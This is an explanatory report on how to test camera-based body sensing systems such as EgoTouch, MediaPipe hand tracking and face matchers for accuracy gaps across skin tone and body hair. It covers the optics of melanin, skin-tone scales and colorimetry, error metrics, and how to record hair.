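# Testing camera-based body sensing for gaps across skin tone and body hair

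## How cameras sense bodies, and why skin and hair could matter

Camera-based body sensing uses a camera and software to measure something about a person without attaching a sensor to them. Virtual and augmented reality headsets track the wearer's hands this way, so the wearer can pinch or tap instead of using a controller. Other systems recognise faces, detect pedestrians in front of cars, track whole-body movement or estimate the pulse from tiny colour changes in the skin. Most current systems rely on neural networks, which are programs trained on many example images instead of built from hand-written rules.

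All of these systems rely on light that a person's body reflects into a lens. Skin tone, meaning how light or dark the skin is, affects how much light the body reflects, and hair can cover the skin completely. Journalists and researchers have reported systems that fail more often on some people, and skin tone and hair are plausible causes. But either could cause errors at several points between the lens and the final output, and so could many other factors.

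*EgoTouch* (Mollyn and Harrison, 2024) is a good example of camera-based body sensing because it includes every stage. It turns the wearer's skin into a touch surface using only a colour camera on the headset. The camera exposes a frame, and a detector finds the hands and marks points on them. Software then rotates and scales the image and cuts out a small patch around each outstretched fingertip. From each patch, a neural network estimates a touch score and force, and the software converts the score into touch-down and touch-up events, much as a phone screen does. Face recognisers and pulse readers follow roughly the same steps but output an identity or a heart rate.

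### What reaches the sensor

Melanin, the main pigment of skin, sits in the epidermis, the thin outer layer. Light passes through this layer, scatters in the tissue underneath, and partly comes back out through the pigment a second time. The granules that hold melanin fill about 1% of the epidermis in very fair skin and 43% in very dark skin, according to *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy*.

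How much those granules absorb depends heavily on the colour of the light. Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues (2024), in *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies*, give the formula

μ = 519 cm⁻¹ × (λ / 500 nm)^−3.53

where λ is the wavelength and μ the absorption coefficient: the larger it is, the less far light travels before the granule absorbs it. Worked through, μ comes to about 750 per centimetre for blue light (450 nm), 370 for green (550 nm), 205 for red (650 nm) and 80 for near-infrared (850 nm), which the eye cannot see. Dark skin therefore returns less light overall, and the loss is worst in blue and green. Measurements on people point the same way. Vasudevan and colleagues report that reflected light falls as melanin rises across the Fitzpatrick types, six skin types that dermatologists first defined by how skin burns and tans, with the biggest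 changes at short wavelengths.

A camera on automatic exposure usually aims for a medium brightness across all or part of the frame. When a person stands in front of a sunny window, the bright background makes the camera lower the exposure, so the face comes out dark, and faces with dark skin come out darkest. Fine detail becomes fainter as the recorded skin gets darker. Suppose a skin crease returns 5% less light than the skin around it, and the camera records brightness in proportion on a scale from 0 to 255. The crease is 9 steps darker than the surrounding skin if that skin is recorded at 180, but only 2 steps darker if it is recorded at 40, and random sensor noise can hide a difference that small. Most cameras brighten the shadows before saving an image, but this amplifies the noise along with the detail.

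Consistent lighting does not remove the difference in brightness between skin tones. In *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022) measured the brightness of facial skin in 127,319 mugshot-style photographs with consistent indoor lighting and a plain grey background. Average brightness was about 139 for African-American men and 144 for African-American women, compared with 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women. When photographs of two different people were both too dark or both too bright, the face matcher more often mistook them for the same person. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the loss of facial detail in underexposed and overexposed images.

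Light skin can also lead to worse results. In *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of photographs of the same woman and found lower similarity scores for Caucasian than for African-American women. Many of the light faces had large patches close to pure white. When the team kept only pairs with a better spread of brightness across the skin, the gap between the two groups' scores shrank by up to 57.6%. This suggests that overexposure contributed to the gap, but selecting good photographs afterwards gives weaker evidence than taking new ones, because overexposed pictures may differ from the rest in other ways.

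The camera also matters. Sirotin (2021) described a test in which one face matcher processed images from 11 camera systems. Scores were higher for people with lighter faces, but the strength of this effect depended on the camera system. *RGB Camera-based Physiological Sensing* (2021) attributes part of the problem to history, stating that manufacturers designed most consumer cameras to capture lighter skin more effectively. Sirotin's result would fit that explanation but does not prove it.

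### Finding the hand or face

EgoTouch passes its frames to MediaPipe, a free toolkit from Google. In *On-Device, Real-Time Hand Tracking with MediaPipe*, Bazarevsky and Zhang (2019) explain that one model first looks for a palm in the whole image, since a palm is simpler and more rigid than a hand with spread fingers. A second model then places 21 landmarks, points such as fingertips and knuckles, in the cropped image of the hand. They add that hands lack the strong contrast that faces have around the eyes and mouth, so a hand detector also needs cues from the surroundings, such as the arm. The background probably matters for all skin tones, since a dark hand can be hard to distinguish from a dark sofa, as can a pale hand from a pale wall.

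Older methods looked for skin by its colour, which is the most obvious way skin tone could affect the results. *Color Invariant Skin Segmentation* (Xu, Sarkar and Abbott, 2022) tested several methods on a standard image set, scoring each out of 100 with a measure that drops when the software misses skin or labels background as skin. One set of colour rules scored between 67 and 71 on Fitzpatrick types I to V and 47 on type VI. A neural network had a much smaller gap, scoring between 87 and 92 on types I to V and 85 on type VI, although its training images contained few people with the darkest skin.

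Swapping detectors can have a similar effect with faces. Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, tested two automatic photo kiosks for travellers on 624 volunteers, then ran free detection software on one kiosk's images. An older detector, which works from simple patterns of light and dark, missed 8.36% of the faces and was more likely to miss volunteers with darker measured skin. A neural detector missed none. On posed photographs of the same people against a grey background, the older detector missed only 0.32%. Dark skin alone therefore does not explain the misses, which were much more common in the quick kiosk pictures, where some volunteers also wore hats or glasses.

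A beard hides the lower face and can distort brightness readings so much that Wu and colleagues excluded everything below the nose from theirs. Hair also adds texture, and how visible it is depends on the skin beneath. Black hairs stand out on a pale forearm but are nearly invisible on a dark one. If a study records only skin tone or only hair, researchers could easily attribute the effect of the unrecorded trait to the recorded one.

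### From the crop to an answer

Normalisation is meant to make every crop look alike. EgoTouch rotates each finger to point upward, scales the image by the distance between the last finger joint and the tip, and crops a patch about 4 cm wide at 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel then covers roughly 0.4 mm, several times the width of a body hair, so hairs blur into a faint mottling. The crop also depends on the hand tracker's landmarks. If the tracker misplaces the fingertip on some people's hands, the touch network gets a poor crop for them, even if it would have done well with a good one.

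The touch network relies on subtle visual cues. Mollyn and Harrison built EgoTouch around the observation that skin dents under a finger, which changes the shading around the contact and the shape of the finger's shadow. On darker skin, the same dent and shadow span fewer brightness steps, as in the crease calculation above. Hair can break up the shadow's edge. Palms are hairless and, in people with dark skin, much lighter than the rest of the arm, so a test on palms alone is weak evidence of how well the network works on forearms.

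Pigment and hair are both visible on the back of the hand. *DeltaDorsal* (Huang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) estimates finger positions from how the skin there stretches and the tendons rise, which helps when the hand blocks a headset camera's view of the fingers. Its network compares the current image with one of the same hand at rest. In principle, this comparison cancels whatever stays constant, including the hand's colour and hair, but it cannot recover creases that the camera failed to record. The 12 participants had skin tones from 2 to 7 on the ten-step Monk Skin Tone scale, so the study did not test the three darkest tones.

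Training images affect how accurately these systems sense bodies. Bazarevsky and Zhang found that their hand landmark model had an average error of 25.7% of palm size when trained only on computer-generated hands, 16.1% when trained on about 30,000 real photographs, and 13.4% when trained on both. The model did worse on hands unlike those it was trained on. A system could likewise do worse on people whose skin or hair is rare in its training set, but this would need to be tested.

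The last step is the threshold, the score above which the system outputs a detection or a match. MediaPipe's tracker gives each frame a confidence score, and when the score drops below a threshold, the software searches the whole image again. Meta's *Limitations & Mitigations*, a guide for headset developers (updated August 2026), describes a similar rule in which the headset stops showing the hand below a certain confidence. If dim images or sparse training data slightly lower one group's scores, a single threshold will reject that group more often. Meta's guide lists long fingernails, nail polish, tattoos, rings and hand size as personal traits that may affect tracking, but not skin tone or body hair.

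### Infrared and depth cameras

Some systems avoid visible light. A time-of-flight camera sends out near-infrared light and calculates distance from the delay before the light returns. Room lighting then matters less, and so should skin tone, since by the formula above melanin absorbs about a fifth as much at 850 nm as it does in green light. Some difference remains, though. *Towards comparable quality-assured Azure Kinect body tracking results in a study setting* notes that a return signal that is too weak, or strong enough to saturate the sensor, can give an invalid depth reading. In *Distance Error Correction in Time-of-Flight Cameras Using Asynchronous Integration Time*, depth was far less accurate on black surfaces than on white ones, but the test object was a printed colour chart, so the result may not apply to skin.

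There is less direct evidence from people. *Silent Speech Eyewear Interface*, a paper on glasses that use infrared distance sensors to recognize silently mouthed words, predicts weaker results on extremely dark skin and when long hair or a beard hangs in front of a sensor, but it tested neither case.

### Counting errors

In a hypothetical recording of 1,000 video frames, a finger touches the skin in 200 and hovers above it in 800. The system outputs "touch" on 190 of the touching frames and 40 of the hovering ones. The 10 touching frames it missed are false negatives, a rate of 10 in 200, or 5%. The 40 hovering frames it labeled "touch" are false positives, a rate of 40 in 800, also 5%. Frame accuracy is the share of all frames classified correctly, here 950 in 1,000, or 95%.

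Accuracy is the easiest of these numbers to misread, because a system that never reported a touch would still be right on 80% of the frames. Mollyn and Harrison therefore report both a 96.4% true positive rate for EgoTouch, meaning it missed 3.6% of touches, and a 5.6% false positive rate. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

Landmark error is measured as a distance rather than a count, usually the gap between the estimated point and the true one, divided by the size of the palm so that large and small hands are comparable. If the software places a fingertip 8 mm off on an 80 mm palm, the error is 10%. MediaPipe's 13.4% would be about 11 mm on that hand, but this is an average over all 21 points and can include a much larger error at the thumb.

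### What a gap is

Averages over people hide more. Here are invented results for a face detector that gets one photograph of each of 1,000 people:

| Group | People | Faces missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| Darker skin | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 29 | 2.9% |

A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 97% success. But the gap, meaning the difference in error between the groups, is 19 percentage points, and the smaller group's error rate is twenty times the larger's. Both figures are useful because rates of 0.1% and 2% also differ by a factor of twenty but would affect far fewer people. Cook and colleagues found a real example in the worse of their two kiosks, which failed on 7% of volunteers overall, but on nearly 18% of those in the darkest band of measured skin and on nobody in one of the lighter bands.

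A gap alone does not show its cause. In the same test, glasses, head coverings and older age were also associated with failures. If the darker-skinned volunteers had worn more hats, the hats could have produced a gap that looked like an effect of skin. Anything that varies with skin tone or hair and could itself cause the errors is a confound. Cook and colleagues adjusted for the confounds they had recorded by putting them all into one statistical model, in which measured skin lightness remained a useful predictor and self-reported race did not. Such a model cannot adjust for confounds that were not recorded.

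Early consumer complaints ran into the same difficulty. In December 2009 a YouTube video appeared to show an HP webcam following a white face and losing a Black one. HP replied that its software measured contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and might struggle with too little light in front, according to The Register's *HP probes 'racist' webcams* (2009). Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, agreed about the light but also found that people with more pigment had to sit closer, according to Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* (2009). A year later GameSpot's *Kinect has problems recognizing dark-skinned users?* reported that the face log-in on Microsoft's game camera failed on two dark-skinned employees and worked on a third, while body tracking worked for everyone. One of the two was recognised in a light blue shirt but not in a black one.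 Consumer Reports then tested two players and attributed the problem to "low-level lighting and not directly to players' skin color", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Debunked*. Both players could log in at normal evening light, and neither could in dimmer light. The test showed that light mattered, but with two people and a few light levels it could not show that everyone needed the same amount.

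## Recording skin tone

The invented table above groups 1,000 people by lighter or darker skin. In a real test, somebody has to assign those labels, and the method they use can make a gap look smaller or create a false one. A tester can ask participants how their skin reacts to the sun, hold a colour chart against an arm, press an instrument to the skin, or run software over the recordings afterwards. Running software takes no extra time with participants, but it is the least reliable of these methods.

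### The Fitzpatrick types

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, proposed his skin types in 1975 to help doctors choose a starting dose of PUVA that would not burn the patient. PUVA was a new psoriasis treatment that combined a light-sensitising drug with ultraviolet A light. Patients with similar hair and eye colour often could not tolerate the same dose, according to EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale*, so Fitzpatrick sorted patients by how their skin reacted to the sun. Examine, a health-information site that cites his 1988 paper, describes this as the reaction to about 45 to 60 minutes of noon sun in early summer. Type I always burns and never tans, type II burns easily and tans with difficulty, type III burns moderately and then tans, and type IV rarely burns and tans easily.

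*Fitzpatrick skin typing* (Sachdeva, 2009) instead traces types I to III to a 1972 sunscreen study in Brisbane. In both accounts, the first people Fitzpatrick classified were fair-skinned. *Skin cancers in skin types IV–VI* (Goon, Banfield and colleagues, 2021) confirms that he designed the scale for people with "white skin". Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, came later, when dermatologists wanted to use the scale on everybody else. As a result, the scale divides white skin into four types by how it burns, but all darker skin into only two, mostly by colour. Later versions often describe type IV as light brown, which helps only a little. If a hand tracker works well on five people of type VI, it may have been tested only on the lighter part of a very wide range.

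*Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) describes how a sunburn scale became a colour label for computer vision. Dermatologists and cosmetics researchers were already using the scale's skin types as shorthand for colour. Computer vision researchers wanted to compare errors between groups of people, but image collections rarely come with race labels, and privacy law restricts collecting them. Skin type looked like a practical substitute. Buolamwini and Gebru used it in *Gender Shades*, their 2018 audit of commercial face classifiers, and many others followed.

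A photograph doesn't show whether a person burns in the sun, so an annotator who marks a face as Fitzpatrick type IV is guessing what colour a type IV person would be. The label also means different things in different studies, depending on whether it came from a questionnaire, a dermatologist or an annotator looking at a screen. Research on image generators has inherited the same labels. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of these generators, cites a 2024 survey by Heldreth and colleagues as evidence that people with darker skin in particular find the scale less inclusive than the alternatives.

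### The Monk Skin Tone scale

The sociologist Ellis Monk developed a ten-step chart that classifies skin by its colour rather than its tendency to burn. The rater holds the chart next to the skin and picks the nearest colour, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Google adopted the chart and promotes it for research on skin-tone bias. Its main advantage over the Fitzpatrick types is that it divides dark skin more finely. It also separates colour from race, which matters because people of one ethnic group can span several steps.

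The accuracy of a skin tone chart depends on its printed colours. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) lists colour consistency among the Monk scale's weaknesses, especially in print. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026) notes that the scale's reference colours come from uncalibrated lighting. Two laboratories using charts from different printers can record different tones for the same forearm. A tester can limit this variation by printing one chart, measuring its patches with an instrument, and using that chart under the same lamp for every participant.

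### Colorimeters, ITA and the hue angle

A colorimeter is a handheld device that presses against the skin, lights the spot with its own lamp and measures the light that comes back. It blocks out room light, so a dim laboratory does not change the reading. The colorimeter reports colour as three numbers, L*, a* and b*. L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white. The a* scale runs from green (negative) to red (positive), and the b* scale from blue (negative) to yellow (positive).

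The individual typology angle (ITA) combines lightness and yellowness into one number, in degrees:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180 / π

The higher the angle, the lighter the skin. Researchers usually divide it into six categories:

| ITA | Category |
|---|---|
| Above 55° | Very light |
| 41° to 55° | Light |
| 28° to 41° | Intermediate |
| 10° to 28° | Tan |
| −30° to 10° | Brown |
| Below −30° | Dark |

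Suppose a colorimeter gives L* = 70 and b* = 15. Then (70 − 50) / 15 is 1.33, and the ITA is 53°, which is light. If a tester instead takes the values from an underexposed photograph of the same skin, with L* at 45 and b* unchanged, the ratio is −0.33 and the ITA is −18°, which is brown, three categories darker. In practice underexposure lowers b* too. A camera that collected a little over a third of the light would lower L* from 70 to 45 and b* from 15 to about 11, for an ITA near −25°, which is still brown.

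A colour cast can cause larger errors because the formula divides by b*. When b* is near zero, small changes in lightness cause large changes in the angle. At b* = 1, an L* of 52 gives 63° (very light) and an L* of 48 gives −63° (dark). Real skin measured with a colorimeter rarely has so little yellow, but skin in a badly white-balanced video easily can.

ITA also ignores redness. Thong and colleagues note that its inventors, who developed the measure for Caucasian skin, acknowledged this gap. Thong and colleagues propose reporting lightness alongside the hue angle, arctan(b*/a*), which runs from red at low values to yellow at high ones, with the dividing line at 55°. Two people who both have L* = 60 and b* = 15 have the same ITA, 34°. If one has a* = 10 and the other a* = 15, their hue angles are 56° and 45°, on either side of the line.

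The hue angle revealed an imbalance that lightness alone would have missed. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, Thong and colleagues found that 47% of faces were light and red, while only 6% were dark and yellow. The hue angle also changes less than ITA in a dim picture, because underexposure shrinks a* and b* by about the same proportion and so barely changes their ratio. Coloured light changes the hue angle, however. A colorimeter measures a* anyway, so recording the hue angle needs no extra measurement.

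### The person's skin and the skin in the picture

Thong and colleagues deliberately measured skin colour from photographs. They wanted the apparent colour, meaning the colour in the image, because that is all a vision system receives. This is a reasonable way to find out whether software performs worse on dark pixels. But apparent colour is misleading for a buyer who wants to know whether a headset fails more often on people with dark skin, because the room's lighting affects both the label and the errors.

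ITA calculated from video can differ greatly from a person's actual skin tone. For a study of reading the pulse from face video, published in *SAMA* in November, Mishra (2026) calculated ITA from the average skin colour in 218 recordings of 111 people, drawn from five public datasets. The values ran from −90° to 94°, and Mishra attributes them mainly to exposure and white balance. An ordinary arctangent cannot exceed 90°, so the top value suggests that the software used a version that tracks the sign of b*, and that the skin in at least one recording measured as slightly blue. In one dataset the participants were light-skinned but dimly exposed, and their median ITA was −46°, well inside the "dark" category.

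Some of that spread may have come from pixels that were not skin. Mishra had no face detector and used a fixed box in the middle of the frame, with a colour rule to pick out the skin inside it. A better mask might have narrowed the range but could not have brightened the dim recordings. Mishra concludes that a tester has to measure skin tone at recording time, with a colour reference and a colorimeter, because nobody can recover it afterwards.

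Automatic classifiers have the same weakness and some of their own. In *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models*, Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani (2024) used a dataset of more than 83,000 American Sign Language videos recorded by 52 signers, many at home. The signers had not given their race or skin tone, so the team ran a free skin-tone classifier on the first frame of each video in which it found a face. By default, the classifier treated most of the videos as black and white. The most common tone was a mid brown when the classifier was set to colour and a light grey when it was set to black and white. Changing that one setting moved the lightness (L*) of the most common tone from about 45 to about 72.

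Atwell and colleagues found that sign recognition worked better on videos with lighter detected skin tones. They caution that the classifier labelled each video separately, so one signer could be given several skin tones, and that lighting may be a confound. A signer in a dark kitchen could get both a darker label and worse recognition, regardless of their actual skin tone.

Newer software may estimate a person's own skin tone better than a formula does. For *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) assembled 7,299 images in varied lighting and asked six annotators to judge each person's true skin tone, ignoring shadows and coloured light. ITA calculated from the pixels matched their judgements on a six-category scale only 24.8% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. General-purpose models that accept images and text matched 40% to 49% of the time, and they tended to classify medium tones as lighter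 than they were. A classifier that Lu trained on the collection reached 74%. Those general-purpose models are now old, so current ones may do better. However, about three-quarters of the images were computer-generated, so they show no real skin that could be measured, and the 74% is only agreement with annotators, who make mistakes.

A sounder approach is to record natural and apparent skin tone in separate columns. The dataset behind *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* records each person's natural tone once and their apparent tone for each image. For both, people chose from six colour swatches, named from "very light" to "dark". The lightest swatch converts to an ITA of about 60° and the darkest to about −52°, so the names at the two ends match the standard categories. With both columns, a tester can check whether errors vary with a person's natural tone or with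 how their skin appears in the image.

### How far people agree

A rater standing next to the participant avoids most of these lighting problems, but raters disagree with one another. The annotators in *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) followed a ten-page protocol to rate photographs on the Monk scale. They chose the same step 38.8% of the time and were within one step of each other 88% of the time. The intraclass correlation was 0.939, where a value close to 1 means that most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the pictures rather than between the raters.

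All three numbers describe the same ratings. Annotators can put people in nearly the same order from light to dark while often disagreeing about whether someone is a 4 or a 5. Before settling on six categories, Lu tried the Monk scale and the 36-step von Luschan scale, and fewer than 30% of the images reached a valid consensus.

A single Monk rating can place someone in a broad band but is too noisy to identify their exact step on the scale. Agreement among annotators also doesn't prove accuracy, because five of them may all give an underexposed photograph the same wrong rating.

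Self-report is convenient but prone to error. Fitzpatrick questionnaires score each answer from 0 to 4 and add up the points. Sachdeva reports, however, that self-assessed sun sensitivity is more accurate for white skin than for brown skin. Self-reported type follows measured lightness across a mixed group of people, but the relationship can disappear within a single ethnic group, and the people a tester most needs to tell apart may all report the same type.

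Participants can also rate themselves on the Monk chart. *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* compared 45 people's self-ratings with tones calculated from photographs taken under neutral frontal light, and the two often differed. The study included no colorimeter readings, so it cannot show which was wrong. Most participants fell between steps 3 and 6, which leaves the darkest skin untested.

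### Where to draw the lines

Researchers who sort participants into "light" and "dark" groups by ITA draw the line in different places. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) counts any ITA under 30° as dark. The usual conversion to Fitzpatrick types, as Thong and colleagues give it, counts anything above 28° as light. A person at 29° is therefore dark under the first definition, light under the second, and "intermediate" in the table above.

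Cabanas and colleagues grouped the same photographs twice, once by ITA and once by lightness and hue, and checked how well one program read emotions from the faces. When the program labelled a dark-skinned face as surprised, it was right 83% of the time with ITA grouping and 12% of the time with lightness and hue. Only the grouping changed, not the program or its answers. Part of the difference is due to small samples, since the dark group under lightness and hue had just 52 of the 2,864 test images, spread over eight emotions. Cabanas and colleagues prefer lightness and hue as the more consistent method, but 52 images are too few to show which grouping measures the gap more accurately.

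The number of groups matters too. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, trained four neural networks to tell benign from malignant skin lesions in two public image sets. They then calculated the gaps between skin-tone groups, first with three groups and then with six. Every gap grew, for every network on both image sets:

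| Measure | Average gap, three groups | Average gap, six groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.4 points | 16.6 points |
| True positive rate | 20.9 points | 28.6 points |
| False positive rate | 13.6 points | 21.8 points |

Splitting skin tones into finer groups can never shrink the gap between the best and worst group. A group's accuracy is an average over its parts, so at least one part does as badly as the whole or worse, and at least one does as well or better. Three broad groups can therefore hide a real problem. Paxton and colleagues found that performance had local dips instead of rising or falling steadily with skin tone, and broad groups average out those dips.

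The other part is noise. If a system is right 80% of the time for everybody and is tested on 120 people, splitting them into three groups of 40 produces an average gap of about 11 points between the best and worst group by chance alone. Splitting them into six groups of 20 produces a gap of about 23 points. On one image set, Paxton and colleagues found that the gap in F1, a score that combines missed lesions with false alarms, grew by 33 to 42 points, and they suggest that a few mistakes in very small groups had a large effect.

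Their solution is to treat skin tone as a continuous quantity and estimate how performance changes with it. Testers who need groups should choose the boundaries before seeing any errors, so that they can't pick the split that makes the gap look largest or smallest. Keeping the raw L*, a* and b* readings lets others redraw the boundaries later.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Random labelling errors usually make a gap look smaller. The invented face detector from earlier missed 1% of 900 lighter-skinned people and 20% of 100 darker-skinned ones. Suppose a rater swaps one label in ten at random. The "darker" group now holds 90 people with darker skin and 90 with lighter skin, and its miss rate falls to 10.5%. The "lighter" group holds 810 lighter-skinned people and 10 darker-skinned ones, and its miss rate rises slightly to 1.2%. The measured gap is 9.3 points, about half the real gap of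 19 points.

The effect is this large because the darker-skinned group is small. Mislabeling one-tenth of the 900 lighter-skinned people puts 90 of them in a group that should have only 100. With 500 people in each group, the same rater would reduce the measured gap only from 19 points to 15.2. A balanced sample therefore makes the estimates less sensitive to labeling errors as well as more precise.

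Random errors in measuring skin tone also flatten the line when a tester plots sensing error against a continuous tone measure. On average, the slope is multiplied by the variance in true tone divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the measurement errors. If participants' true individual typology angle (ITA) has a standard deviation of 30° and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 15°, the factor is 900 / (900 + 225), or 0.8, so the slope comes out a fifth too shallow. An audit with noisy labels that finds no gap is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

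Skin-tone labeling errors that are not random can make the measured gap too large or too small. Suppose 1,000 people all have the same skin tone, but 100 of them sit in dim light, where the detector misses 20% of faces, compared with 1% elsewhere. A program that labels skin tone from the pictures will label those 100 people as dark-skinned, and the tester will report a 19-point skin-tone gap that is entirely due to the lighting. The sign-language videos and the pulse recordings are open to this kind of error, and collecting more of them would not remove it.

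The labels used as correct answers can go wrong in the same way. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) examined SkinCon, a set of dermatology images on which annotators marked visible features. Within the same disease, the odds that annotators marked redness were about one-sixth as high on dark skin as on light skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so they may well have missed some of it. There was no evidence of a difference for features such as raised bumps. Hand-tracking tests could have this problem whenever a person marks fingertips or the moment of contact from video. If creases and shadows are faint on dark skin, the labels will be less accurate for the same people on whom the system struggles. A separate sensor that registers the touch avoids this.

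### What medical regulators ask for

Regulators have thought most about pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and shine light through it to estimate blood oxygen. They have no camera, but pigment can affect their readings, and the rules for testing them are a useful model. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that manufacturers test at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Compliance was poor, and a study in JAMA found that only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour, according to Sleep Review.

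FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) goes much further. It recommends at least 150 healthy participants, each with a Monk rating of the forehead by eye and an ITA measurement of the forehead by colorimeter. At least a quarter of the participants should fall into each of three Monk groups (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10). With groups this broad, a one-step disagreement between raters matters only for people near the two boundaries.

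Under the draft, at least half of the people rated 8 to 10 should have a forehead ITA of −50° or lower, so that the darkest group isn't filled with people who barely qualify. With b* at 10, that means an L* of about 38 or less. Manufacturers should also measure ITA where the sensor touches the body, since a finger and a forehead can differ. They should submit their procedure for assigning Monk ratings, and an appendix covers how to print the chart. The agency says the Monk scale is no substitute for recording race and ethnicity, which it wants recorded separately.

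None of this is binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finalising the guidance was only a second-tier priority for the coming fiscal year. The International Organization for Standardization moved sooner, publishing its revised pulse oximeter standard, *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), in April. The standard's contents list from DIN, the German standards body, includes an annex on accuracy, sample size and "pigmentation differential bias". The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The FDA guidance and the ISO standard both cover oximeters, so a company testing a headset or a face camera can borrow the method, but neither document requires it to.

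### What to record

The most useful record for a camera test is a colorimeter reading taken on the day of the recording. Testers should measure the forehead, to allow comparison with other studies, and the skin the camera will record, which is the forearm and palm for a touch system like EgoTouch, the back of the hand for DeltaDorsal, and the cheek for a pulse reader. They should average three readings at each spot to reduce the effect of freckles and uneven contact. They should also use the same light pressure each time, because pressing hard pushes blood out of the skin and changes its colour. The file should keep L*, a* and b* along with the ITA and the model of the instrument. It should also include the date, because a summer tan can move a person by one or more skin tone categories.

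The next item to record is a Monk rating, made with the same printed chart under one lamp of known colour. The file should include who gave the rating: the participant, a member of staff or an annotator working from pictures. Ideally, two people rate each participant without seeing each other's answer or the system's results, so that the study can report its own rater agreement instead of citing another study's figure. Fitzpatrick type is worth adding only when a study has to be comparable with older ones, and the file should then note whether it came from the sunburn questions or a visual estimate.

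A colour card in the first few seconds of every recording lets a tester calculate how much the exposure and white balance shifted the skin's colour in the picture. The card does not replace a colorimeter, but a team without one can photograph each participant's skin beside the card, in one fixed position under one lamp, and calculate a corrected ITA from that photograph. The team should describe this as an estimate from an image and check it against a borrowed colorimeter on at least a few people, including some with the darkest skin in the study.

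## Recording body hair and isolating its effect

Researchers should record body hair alongside skin readings, but few do. EgoTouch appears to be the only camera-based system whose developers have published a test for arm hair. Mollyn and Harrison found no sign that hair reduced its accuracy, but only three of their 15 participants had dense hair. Even datasets built to check for bias leave body hair out. The dataset behind *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* records the type, style and colour of head hair, notes beards and moustaches, and outlines the skin of each arm, but does not record arm hair.

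### The forearm scale

EgoTouch's hair scale comes from a cancer study, *Forearm hair density and risk of keratinocyte cancers in Australian adults* (2016). Von Schuckmann, Hughes and colleagues suspected that some skin cancers start in the stem cells of hair follicles, which might put people with hairier skin at higher risk. Examiners graded each participant's hair by comparing the middle of the forearm with four standard photographs. The 715 participants had an average age of 61. People with dense hair developed each of the two cancers studied at more than twice the rate of people with sparse hair.

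Mollyn and Harrison call the four grades nil, sparse, moderate and dense. Participants graded themselves using a printed copy of the scale, and 4 chose nil, 6 sparse, 2 moderate and 3 dense. Self-grading is quick, but a participant sees only their own arm and may not know what counts as moderate.

One hair grade per person is also too coarse for a system that works on several parts of the arm. EgoTouch participants touched the outer forearm, inner forearm, palm and back of the hand. Palms have no hair and inner forearms usually have little. If hair lowered accuracy by 4 points on the outer forearm and the back of the hand but not on the other two spots, the average across all four would fall by only 2 points. A tester should grade each spot separately and analyse the hairy spots on their own.

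### Counting and measuring hairs

A tester who wants a number instead of a grade can mark a small patch of skin, photograph it close up beside a ruler and count the hairs. *Body hair counts during hair length reduction procedures* (2015) reports that measurements from one computer-assisted method varied by less than 2.3% for hair density and less than 4% for hair thickness. But the body sites photographed had good natural contrast between hair and skin, and the researchers dyed the hair at some sites before photographing them. The method may be less precise for fair hair on pale skin or black hair on dark skin. Dye could help in those cases if the tester applies it after filming the sensing test.

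Grading by eye captures some of the same information as measuring hairs. Barth's *Semi-quantitative measurements of body hair in hirsute women* compared visual scores with measured hair width in 88 women with excess body hair, and the two correlated on the forearm. Barth used a different visual scale, so the result only indirectly supports using the four photographs.

Hair counts alone can mislead, because two arms with the same number of hairs can look very different. *The hair cycle on the human thigh and upper arm* (1985) found no difference in follicle density between 11 women and nine men, but the men's hairs were 1.42 times as long on the upper arm and three times as long on the thigh. Longer hairs cover more of the picture, which may also explain why all 169 people with dense hair in the cancer study were men. Rankings based on the photographs probably reflect the amount of visible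 hair rather than the number of follicles.

Colour matters as much as length. Suppose a black hair 0.05 mm wide crosses one of the 0.4 mm pixels in an EgoTouch crop, covering an eighth of it. If the camera records the hair at 30 on the scale from 0 to 255, the effect depends on the skin:

| Hair and skin | Skin brightness | Hair brightness | Pixel darkens by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair, light skin | 180 | 30 | 19 steps |
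| Fair hair, light skin | 180 | 150 | 4 steps |
| Black hair, dark skin | 50 | 30 | 2 to 3 steps |

On light skin, black hair is therefore about twice as prominent as the skin crease in the earlier example, while on dark skin the hair and the crease are about equally faint. A study that records only hair density would group all three arms together.

The hair record should include the grade at each spot, a close-up photograph with a colour card, and the hair's colour and typical length. A tester can use the photograph to calculate contrast, the average difference in brightness between hairs and the skin beside them. Asking whether participants shave, wax or bleach their arms also helps, since someone who waxed last week will look like someone graded nil.

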